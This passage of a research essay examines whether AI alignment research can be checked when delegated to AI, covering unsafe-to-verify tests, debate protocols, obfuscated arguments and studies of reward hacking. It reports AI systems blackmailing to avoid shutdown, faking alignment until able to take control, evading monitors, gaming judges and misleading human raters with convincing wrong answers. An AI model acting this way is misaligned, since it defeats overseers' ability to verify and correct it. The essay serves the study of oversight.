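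Researchers can partly fix this by training the AI with markers who can judge only level 1, then asking an expert to mark its work on level 2. If the AI has learned merely to please its markers, the expert will see the errors. This is a much better test than using competent markers throughout, because it recreates the gap between marker and AI on work that an expert can still check. Weak-to-strong experiments are based on the same idea.

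The remaining step is to infer that what works on physics problems will also work on safety cases, which differ in kind as well as in difficulty. The evidence so far gives this limited support. The best method that Wen and colleagues' agents found carried over only partly from chat data to judging programs, and both are ordinary tasks with clear answers. Success across many unrelated subjects, including some philosophy, would make the fourth premise much more believable, but the last step, to alignment, would still require judgement.

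### How much conceptual work has to come first

The argument is of little use if people need major conceptual advances before they can build an alignment MVP. An alignment MVP could do conceptual research, but it can't help with the advances needed to build it. If people couldn't make those advances alone, they would need help from an AI that did not yet meet the standard.

Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that no major untestable advance is necessary at this stage. He compares the task to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require its builders to make many discoveries in physics first. He thinks the task mainly requires a lot more empirical research of the kind people already do. He accepts that a safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk, but he hopes people can do that part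 without much AI help. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence, however, will require a lot of conceptual research.

Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual research is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He lists several arguments for the first view but finds none decisive.

One argument compares superintelligence to a rocket, which engineers have to understand extremely well because it involves extreme forces. On this argument, experiments alone can't provide the equivalent understanding of minds and values. Carlsmith agrees that deep understanding is probably necessary, but he asks how much of what engineers needed to know about rockets and nuclear reactors came from ideas that no one could check with experiments or mathematics. Physics provides deep understanding, and people can test it.

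Another argument is that experiments can detect a problem without curing it. If researchers keep changing a model until their test no longer finds deception, they may have selected a model that deceives in ways the test misses. Carlsmith accepts this danger but thinks it depends on how researchers use the test. Training a model directly against a test selects for undetected deception much more strongly than using the test only to check the finished model.

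*Alignment is not solved* is closer to the other end. Leike thinks simple interventions have been very effective on current models, though he doesn't dismiss conceptual work. For example, Anthropic wanted to stop its models from taking harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. It added training examples, practice situations and synthetic data about which behaviour to reward. By its measurements, the problem fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models. Leike expects the automated alignment researcher to arrive through a series of similar small improvements.

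Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, agrees that current models are pretty well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. The models that misbehaved wrote down their bad reasoning, and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. When a problem is this visible, researchers can try a fix, check the result and try again.

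Hubinger is most worried about training models on tasks that last months or years, such as running a business, which developers have barely begun to do. A model trained this way may get better results by gathering money and influence and by avoiding interference. He fears that enough of this training could produce a model that pursues its own long-term goals and pretends to be aligned to keep them. Success in preventing blackmail in test scenarios is weak evidence about such a model.

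Hubinger wants AI to eventually do most of the work on these hard problems, but he doesn't think people can wait for that. He argues that if human researchers aren't working on the problems themselves, they won't know what they are building the automated researcher to do and can't give it feedback on how well it is doing. Humans therefore need to do some conceptual work to be able to check the AI's work, even if the AI could have produced the same ideas.

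The post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research differs less from other fields than people suppose, but it gives two reasons why safety research may be harder to automate than capability research. First, it may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs, which are probably harder to get from an AI than normal science. Second, people can't safely test their techniques on a superintelligence.

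### Tests that are too dangerous to run

In a 2026 note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin calls tasks with this second difficulty "unsafe to verify". The most informative feedback is often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it helps them, but if it is poisonous, they may die before anyone finds out. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but may not predict what it does in a person.

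Griffin illustrates the trade-off with three ways to train an AI to make money:

- Reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet. Nobody loses anything if it trades badly, but success with pretend money may not carry over to a real market.
- Reward it for increasing the value of a real trading wallet. The result is more informative, and mistakes cost real money.
- Reward it for increasing the value of a company by any legal means. This is closest to the result that the owner wants, but it also brings the greatest financial and legal risks.

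A developer can move through these stages gradually and learn something at each one. Griffin thinks that even at the last stage, an irresponsible company might get several rounds of useful feedback, since it could survive some bad results. The same is true of much capability research, where the feedback comes from benchmarks. Griffin claims only that it is usually safe to measure whether AI has become more capable, not that it is safe to build more capable AI.

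Alignment may have no such middle stages. The direct test is to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned, and the safe alternatives are indirect and sometimes poor substitutes. For example, Griffin warns against training an AI to produce whatever looks like good alignment research to human evaluators. He leaves open whether people can find tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct. He considers this a crux for whether automated alignment research can keep up with capability research.

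Karnofsky contrasts AI safety with car safety, where such tests exist. Companies crash test cars, and drivers try them in places with little traffic. If a fault still gets through, it usually leads to a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design. Drug trials can similarly limit the damage by starting with a few volunteers and low doses. These precautions work because a faulty car or drug can't prevent people from withdrawing it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might.

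A task is checkable in this sense only if an experiment or trial use can safely show whether the work is right, in time for the decision that depends on it. If any experiment counted, the alignment of a superintelligence would be checkable, because someone could deploy it and see whether a catastrophe followed. But that check would give an overseer no reason to delegate the research that made the system, because if the system were misaligned, the check would cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

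Both conditions can be hard to apply. To know whether a trial is safe, an overseer needs some idea of what the system will do in it, which may be what the research was meant to find out. An overseer can avoid this problem when containment doesn't depend on the system behaving well, for example when a small model runs on an isolated computer and is too weak to escape. Fewer trials will meet that standard as systems become more capable.

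The amended definition also rules out some harmless conceptual work. Suppose an AI argues that two future models might cooperate to evade their monitors, and the team responds by monitoring them separately. Nobody can test the argument until those models exist. But if it is wrong, the team has only run a second monitor it didn't need, so delegating the search for such arguments is fairly safe. Delegation would be less safe if the AI argued that the team could remove a monitor.

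### A training method that removes deception

Suppose researchers train a small model to conceal its mistakes from users. They call it a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. It conceals a mistake in 400 of 1,000 test conversations. The researchers then apply a new training method that an AI proposed, and the model conceals no mistakes in another 1,000 conversations.

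This is good evidence about the small model. If it still concealed mistakes in 0.3% of such conversations, a test of 1,000 would find no concealment only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But at a rate just below 0.3%, a model that has a million conversations a day could still conceal mistakes in nearly 3,000 of them, and the estimate applies only to conversations like those in the test.

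Karnofsky considers almost exactly this case and suggests that the training may have improved the results by making the model less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. The researchers in this experiment can largely rule out better deception because they know which mistakes the model made. They have more trouble ruling out that the model is honest only when it expects a check. The experiment leaves more questions open for a stronger model.

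| Question | What the experiment shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the small model stop concealing mistakes in conversations like the tests? | Yes, almost always | The experiment itself |
| Does it stop when it expects no check? | Little, if it can recognise the tests | Tests that it can't tell from ordinary use |
| Would the method remove the same planted habit from a stronger model? | Nothing directly | Repeating the experiment on the stronger model in containment |
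| Would it work on a stronger model that became deceptive without anyone intending it? | Nothing directly | Trying it on such a model, with a reliable way to recognise its deception |
| Would a stronger model stay honest when it could take control? | Nothing directly | Giving it a real opportunity, which nobody can do safely |

Researchers can make progress on every question except the last. The question about unintended deception is already much harder than those above it, because researchers need to know when the model is deceiving them. If they planted the habit themselves, they can see the number of deceptions fall from 400 before the training to zero after it. But a model that deceives well on its own might appear to commit none at either point, and researchers would then learn nothing about the method.

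Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run the last test, but he doesn't think this makes experiments inadequate. People often predict accurately what will happen in a situation they have never observed. For example, before he hands a man called Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. He argues that the objection succeeds only if someone can explain why a real chance to take control would make such a difference to an AI's behaviour.

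Karnofsky explains this with Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him. They show their contempt once they have power. An AI trying to avoid modification has a similar reason to behave well while people control it and to stop when they no longer do. Carlsmith's confidence in Bob also draws on wide experience of what ordinary people do with knives. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could take control of the world, so the analogy supports a much weaker conclusion about them.

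Hubinger thinks developers may eventually have to train a model with a method they trust even though they can't reliably evaluate the result, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. He suspects the best evidence for such a method will come from careful tests on model organisms beforehand. He also hopes studying a model's internals can preserve some direct feedback, because a more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test without being better at avoiding thoughts about the test. Karnofsky warns that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to arrange its internals in misleading ways, though he thinks this would be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively.

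### Small steps between models

Developers can test a method on each new model and rely on it only for the next, slightly more capable one, instead of applying a result from a small model directly to a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues describe this hope in their outline of an automated research programme. If the capability gap stays small, each generation of AI may be able to do the extra research needed to align its successor. Griffin says people may disagree about safe feedback because they disagree about how continuous progress will be. One commenter under his note finds the record encouraging because AI progress has been rapid but very continuous, and more frequent releases have narrowed the gaps between models.

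Gradual progress helps most if problems first appear in a mild form. A model that is only beginning to deceive people will probably do it badly, so researchers can notice the deception, study it and improve their methods before a more skilful model arrives. Hubinger reports that some current models try to hide their misalignment but aren't very good at it, which is much better than first encountering deception in a superintelligence.

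But a small step in capability can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose an AI would try to take control only if it judged its chance of success to be at least 90%. It would behave equally well at 20%, 50% and 89%, so a long series of reassuring tests would give no warning before it reached 90%. Each generation of models may also be slightly better at recognising tests, so a steady fall in measured deception could mean either that the models are becoming more honest or that they are hiding more of their deception.

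Developers can also change how they train a model a lot while its benchmark scores rise only a little. If Hubinger is right about long business tasks, the first model trained heavily on them could have a new reason to deceive people while scoring only slightly higher than its predecessor. An overseer who compared the two models by capability alone would wrongly conclude that the old results still applied.

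Small steps leave time for testing only if they don't come too quickly. Karnofsky worries that once AI systems have roughly human abilities, companies will use many copies of them to build better ones, just when safety researchers have the right systems to study. If a new model appeared every two weeks and a careful trial took three months, about six more models would have appeared before developers learned the result.

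## Checkable with the help of other AI systems

An overseer who can't wait for a trial, or can't run one safely, has to judge the research by examining it, and AI systems could help with that. On this definition, a task is checkable if an overseer with limited time reaches the right verdict with help from AI systems that nobody has to trust. If the check worked only with a trustworthy AI, the overseer would still need a way to tell whether an AI can be trusted. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to develop help that doesn't depend on such trust.

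### Taking one claim apart

Suppose an AI reports that its new training method reduced how often a model deceives users, from 40% of test conversations to 20%. The overseer has an hour, which is far too little time to read the code and all the conversations.

One form of help is decomposition, which breaks the question of whether the report is right into smaller questions. An AI assistant might propose these five:

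- Does the training code do what the report describes?
- Did the training data leave out the test conversations?
- Does the scoring program recognise deception correctly?
- Is the fall too large to be due to chance?
- Does the model behave just as well when it can't tell that it is in a test?

Each of these questions is still too big, so the assistant keeps splitting them until the overseer can answer each piece in a minute. The answers to the pieces then determine the answers to the larger questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this approach "factored cognition".

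If the assistant splits every question into five, four times over, the overseer faces 625 small questions, or more than ten hours of work. Developers can save time by training a model to imitate people's answers to small questions. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained that developers can then train another model to imitate a team that hands subtasks to the first model, and repeat the process to reach larger and larger questions.

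Debate saves a human judge time because the judge examines only the part of the work that two AIs disagree about. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

In the example, one AI defends the report and another attacks it. The attacker claims that the scoring program counts a refusal to answer as honest. The defender replies that refusals were too rare to matter. The attacker then points the overseer to the line in the results file showing that the new model refused in 300 of 1,000 conversations. The reported improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more often, and the overseer has learned this without reading any code.

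The attacker chooses which objection to raise. If it is skilled, it picks the most damaging one, so a defender who can answer that objection can probably answer the weaker ones too. A single line of argument can therefore be evidence about the whole report.

Irving and colleagues stress that a debate should continue after the judge feels sure, until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge could have been confident of either destination, depending on when they stopped the debate.

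All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

### What a perfect debate could settle

In a theoretical version of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which is also what "quickly" means in the definition of NP. This judge can settle the questions in NP by examining a single answer with its certificate. It can settle any question in PSPACE if two sides debate, play optimally, and may make a number of statements that grows polynomially with the length of the question.

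PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. It includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 15 below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice must split that half the same way. After at most seven splits, she is defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge can refute that by dividing 91 by 7, which leaves no remainder, so Alice loses.

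A hundred splits would be enough for a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about a million trillion trillion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. For any problem that debate can decide, the number of places the judge must look at grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a small, fixed number of places.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies, because research doesn't meet the assumptions behind them. The most demanding assumption is optimal play. Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, and the best counting method the paper mentions takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the size of the range, or about a quadrillion steps for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. For research, optimal play would mean that an AI finds the decisive flaw in a piece of work whenever there is one.

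The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last small question. People misread tables, and they may favour the side that writes better. Some questions may not reduce to a last small question that anyone can settle, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Unlike whether 91 is prime, that does not follow from exact rules.

The judge also needs facts that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. In the refusals example, the results file would have to come from a system that neither AI could alter.

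Finally, the theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly. It doesn't show that training will produce such players, though Irving and colleagues hope it will.

### An error that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on experiments in which people played the game, arguing about physics problems in front of judges who found such problems hard. Several dishonest tactics worked at first, such as making a vague statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save a copy of the AI when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

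Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error but are so long that neither debater can find it. They describe how to make one. A debater defending a false conclusion picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both that the claim is true and that it implies the conclusion. One of these two statements must be false, because a true claim can't imply a false conclusion, but nobody in the debate knows which. The debater then supports each statement in the same way. Each round doubles the number of statements and still leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds there are 1,024.

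In a debate, an argument of 1,000 steps may contain one false step that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then say only that there is an error somewhere. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and needs to check 950 for a 95% chance.

A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who claims it contains a hidden error, and usually 20 checks that find nothing wrong. Whichever way the judge rules on such arguments, they will either accept false conclusions or reject true ones.

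Even a long argument can be checked if it tolerates enough errors. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to fail, then whenever it does fail, checking 20 random steps will find a false one at least 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions lack such arguments.

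The theoretical guarantee is much weaker if the honest debater has only polynomial computing time. Barnes and Christiano write that a judge can then trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge that may use random choices. For those problems, the debater could write out the whole proof for the judge to check, so the debate adds little.

In the discussion of their post, a reader suggested a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy, but can't prove it to a judge without that experience.

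### Rewarding doubt in the right place

Researchers have tried to remove the need for unlimited computing power. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest side can win with limited computing time, but the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long to write down when a person must be able to judge every step.

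*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes what the honest side has to do. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true instead of looking for the error. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgement replaces the estimate. If the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses.

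Suppose the prover splits the 1,000-step obfuscated argument into ten subclaims of 100 steps each. One of them contains an error, but the estimator can't identify which one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover can't locate the error either, it will probably pick a sound subclaim, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. After another split the estimate is off by about one point, and after a third by about a tenth of a point. The prover can't gain much this way, and the estimator has already given the original claim a low probability.

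Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any prover, on average over the questions, without using vastly more computation than the prover does. Their bound on the extra computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice the prover would have to split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

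An estimator could misuse this power by giving low probabilities to sound subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover wins therefore covers only "stable" arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority is certain to fail in the worst case, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each is enough to make it certain to fail in the worst case, so ρ is 10. The method takes less work than writing out the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims,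 so the proof does not guarantee a saving for an argument that needs every subclaim.

The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, and it is a sensible policy for evidence that people can judge only roughly. But it also rules out some safe delegation. For example, a long mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails, so this kind of debate would reject it. Lean can check every step, so the proof would still count as checkable under the mechanical definition.

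The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the mistake, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version. The original authors specialized in designing such protocols, so this is a small example of how the people best placed to notice an error in a written proof can miss it.

### Experiments with weak judges

Researchers test debate by giving a weak judge problems whose answers they already know. In Irving and colleagues' test, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

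In a better-known test from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote passages, and a program verified the quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The judges in this experiment lacked information that they were able to understand. A verified quotation can settle what happened in a story much more easily than whether an experiment shows what its author claims.

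These debaters had not trained to win debates. Training is a harder test because it rewards debaters for convincing the judge, and the judge usually stays the same, so they can learn its weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first debate training that made judges significantly more accurate, after earlier attempts had failed to.

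The more recent paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses maths problems to compare debate with the simpler method of rewarding a single model for earning high scores from an AI judge. With a single model, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and fell because the model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge scored highly. When the researchers trained with debate instead, accuracy rose along with the judge's scores.

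Instead of training a model, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* has it produce several candidates and keeps the one that does best with the judge. Choosing from ten candidates raised accuracy by 20 to 40%. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the judges were weaker models, and the tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In some settings the candidates began to exploit the judge, but more rounds of debate reduced this.

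The same experiments raise doubts about why debate helps. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that improving the critic along with the proposer made no measurable difference compared with keeping the critic fixed. In theory, debate works because each side forces the other to improve, but here most of the benefit seems to have come from having a critic at all.

Full training has had mixed results. In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a research update from July 2026, the proposed answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They found that the incentives went wrong even though the rewards were carefully matched to the theory.

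The judge's ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI. On code, logic and maths, debate was better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating before Gemini 3 Flash. Since Opus 4.5 is only slightly older than Opus 4.6, this is weak evidence that debate would help a person judge AI systems far more capable than any human.

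A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, which makes the experiments possible, but the tasks leave out the work that most needs oversight. Leike's team tried to apply scalable oversight to such work through the hard fuzzy tasks described in *Alignment is not solved*, but made little progress on them in 2025.

The team's best guess is that its labelled fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning. This fits a limit of debate that Barnes and Christiano described. They distinguish what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning from what it has learned by finding patterns in data. Debate suits the first kind of knowledge because the debaters can show the judge the steps. If a fuzzy judgement depends mostly on patterns, the debaters have few steps to show.

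### String theory and the crowd

Carlsmith thinks average online workers would be poorly placed to judge a new string theory paper, even if they could listen to AI systems debate it.

For example, an attacker might claim that a calculation leaves out a correction, and the defender might reply that a symmetry makes the correction zero. The disagreement is now about whether the theory has that symmetry. That is a much smaller question, but the workers can't answer it. The debaters would have to explain the symmetry, the theory and the mathematics behind both, one statement at a time, and an error could go unnoticed in an argument that long.

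Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. Their own experiments had a more basic problem, which was that the online workers they hired as judges gave poor verdicts even in debates on physics problems much easier than string theory. This was at least partly because the workers seemed inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly. These judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

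Decomposition can also make work slower. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which splitting up programming tasks was less efficient than giving each task to one person. He expects it will often be hard to evaluate a paper one paragraph at a time.

Applied strictly, the definition correctly excludes the paper, because the workers would not reliably reach the right verdict. A looser definition that counted any work as checkable once it had gone through a debate would wrongly include the paper.

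Carlsmith thinks people overseeing alignment research would be better placed than these workers, because they would be experts in the subject and would at first be judging work at the level of top human researchers, which he considers substantially easier than judging superhuman work. But he suggests that if AI systems produced superhuman string theory, string theorists might be no better placed to judge it than the crowd. An overseer therefore can't assume that a debate format that works for one generation of AI will work for the next.

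### Subtasks that still need judgement

Expert judges may also disagree about the small questions. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing oversight methods assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Their example is deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next model is scheming. Two AIs could settle every factual dispute about the experiment and still disagree about its relevance.

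A wrong answer to that one question could invalidate a safety assessment that cites the experiment. The judge would then have followed the procedure correctly and still accepted a false conclusion. Combining the answers is also difficult, because doubts about different subtasks may be connected.

Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition still helps as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the original task. It helped in the refusals example because counting refusals is much easier than judging a whole report. They write that it is an open question whether this condition holds for the hardest parts of alignment research.

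Bowkis and colleagues also suggest improving human judgement directly. A laboratory could select and train its judges, require the AI to mark its important decisions, or use the Delphi method, in which experts give opinions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They expect these measures to help but probably not to be enough.

### When the helpers have to be honest

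Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* shows how easily checking can turn into trusting. It sorts tasks into levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone, and level-two tasks with an assistant that learned only from level-one tasks. For level three, they need an assistant that does level-two tasks, and so on.

Writing a large program might be a level-two task, because an assistant can point out bugs and people can confirm them. But if proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test program, people may need another assistant to find mistakes in the test, and they would then be relying on help they can't evaluate directly. Leike acknowledges that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. He worries that an AI might recognise that a task is too difficult for its evaluators and conclude that it can do whatever it wants.

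We can tell whether an overseer is checking a helper's work or trusting it by imagining that an equally capable liar replaces the helper. If the helper's job is to demonstrate bugs, the liar can waste the overseer's time but can't make a working program fail. But if the helper reads the whole program and reports that it found nothing wrong, the overseer is trusting it, because a liar could get any program accepted this way.

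Debate is somewhere in between. The judge can reach the right verdict even if one debater lies, provided the other can expose the lie and tries to win. If both debaters choose not to mention a flaw, the judge will never hear of it. The judge therefore doesn't have to trust that a particular AI is honest, but does have to trust that at least one debater is competent and is really competing with the other. This is easier to believe, but it is still an assumption about the AI systems that the judge can't confirm by watching the debate.

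Overseers can test how much an AI assistant helps them by planting flaws in a piece of work and checking whether they are found with its help. Carlsmith suggests doing this with philosophical arguments. Leike describes an experiment of this kind on summaries, in which people found more flaws when a language model gave them written criticisms, though he called the effect subtle. An assistant may recognise a planted flaw as the kind an AI would invent, which would make its help look better than it is.

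A good record of finding planted flaws is a reason to trust an AI assistant, as it is for a human reviewer. But if the overseer accepts research mainly because a reliable assistant approved it, the case for delegation depends on having a trustworthy AI before the research starts, and checking was supposed to remove that need. The definition avoids this circularity only for work whose flaws people could confirm themselves once someone had pointed them out. Leike considers it a core difficulty to tell whether a particular alignment proposal is that kind of work.

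## How the producer changes what can be checked

An overseer who can check one AI's work on a task may be unable to check another's, even with the same reviewers and the same amount of time, so anyone who claims that a task is checkable has to specify the kind of producer.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to judge whether a piece of work is good. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, while process-focused evaluation examines the system and procedure that produced it. For example, a reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow its claims, or can ask how reputable its authors are and whether other physicists reviewed it.

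Most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who hears a suspect, Bob, give a detailed and consistent account of where he was on the night of a murder. The detective believes him partly because the account is consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented so much consistent detail. If a superintelligence gave the same account word for word, the detail would prove very little, because it could easily invent such detail.

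A manager reviewing an employee's code may catch every accidental bug but miss bugs the employee has hidden. The review is still good enough if the manager has separate reasons to believe that the employee isn't hiding any.

A reviewer who spends three hours on a paper usually assumes that its authors ran the experiments they describe and copied the numbers correctly. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to produce good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Without that evidence, the reviewer has to establish from the paper itself what they would normally assume.

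Carlsmith points out that people who can evaluate alignment research by other people may not be able to evaluate it when an AI produces it. This weakens a natural argument for delegation, which is that if people could solve alignment without AI, they would have to be able to recognise good alignment research, and so could seemingly recognise it from an AI too. Leike's expectation that people will be able to read a human-level AI's research has the same gap, because readers can understand a paper and still be wrong to believe it.

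### The same reviewers, four times the share of flaws

The producer can change how much flawed work passes review. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 pieces of research, of which 60% are sound, and reviewers accept 95% of the sound work and 10% of the flawed work. The laboratory then trains the AI to win the reviewers' approval. The AI produces as much sound work as before, but its flawed work looks better, and the reviewers accept half of it.

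| | Submitted | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Flawed | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 610 | 770 |
| Flawed share | 40% | 6.6% | 26% |

The task and the reviewers are the same in both cases, but the share of accepted work that is flawed has risen from 6.6% to more than 25%. Without better reviewers, the AI would have to produce sound work about 88% of the time to bring that share back to 6.6%.

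The laboratory might not notice the problem, because its reviewers now approve 77% of submissions, up from 61%, which looks like progress. The 10% rate it measured before the training describes how the reviewers handled the old producer's mistakes. The laboratory would have to measure the rate again for the new producer, using work whose flaws it already knows.

Bowkis and colleagues call the cause "optimisation pressure". When reviewers reject a flawed piece of work, training pushes the AI to submit something different next time. The AI can improve its score by getting the work right or, even without intending to deceive anyone, by making the same flaw harder to see. If the reviewers can't tell the two apart, training rewards them equally. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left in AI-generated research will resemble those that people don't spot, and could become harder to spot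 over time.

### An experiment on persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high predicted ratings.

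Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes per question and could read the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests.

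The training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. To measure false acceptance, the researchers looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the story questions, the judges accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. With a different source of ratings, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

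The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But the researchers had rewarded that model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the judges' tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On the stories, the trained model had learned to support its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence.

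Later work has cast serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the study's code and finds that it cut each story to a short opening passage before the model saw it. The paper estimates that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that passage. The model that rated answers during training didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

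They then repeated the training for one of the two story set-ups with a newer model, the full stories and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher ratings while getting worse at the task. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, it learned little. The original problem didn't return, though, so it seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

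Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where the code had also cut off around a third of the problem descriptions. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the experiment shows little about how often standard training leads a model to act on that incentive.

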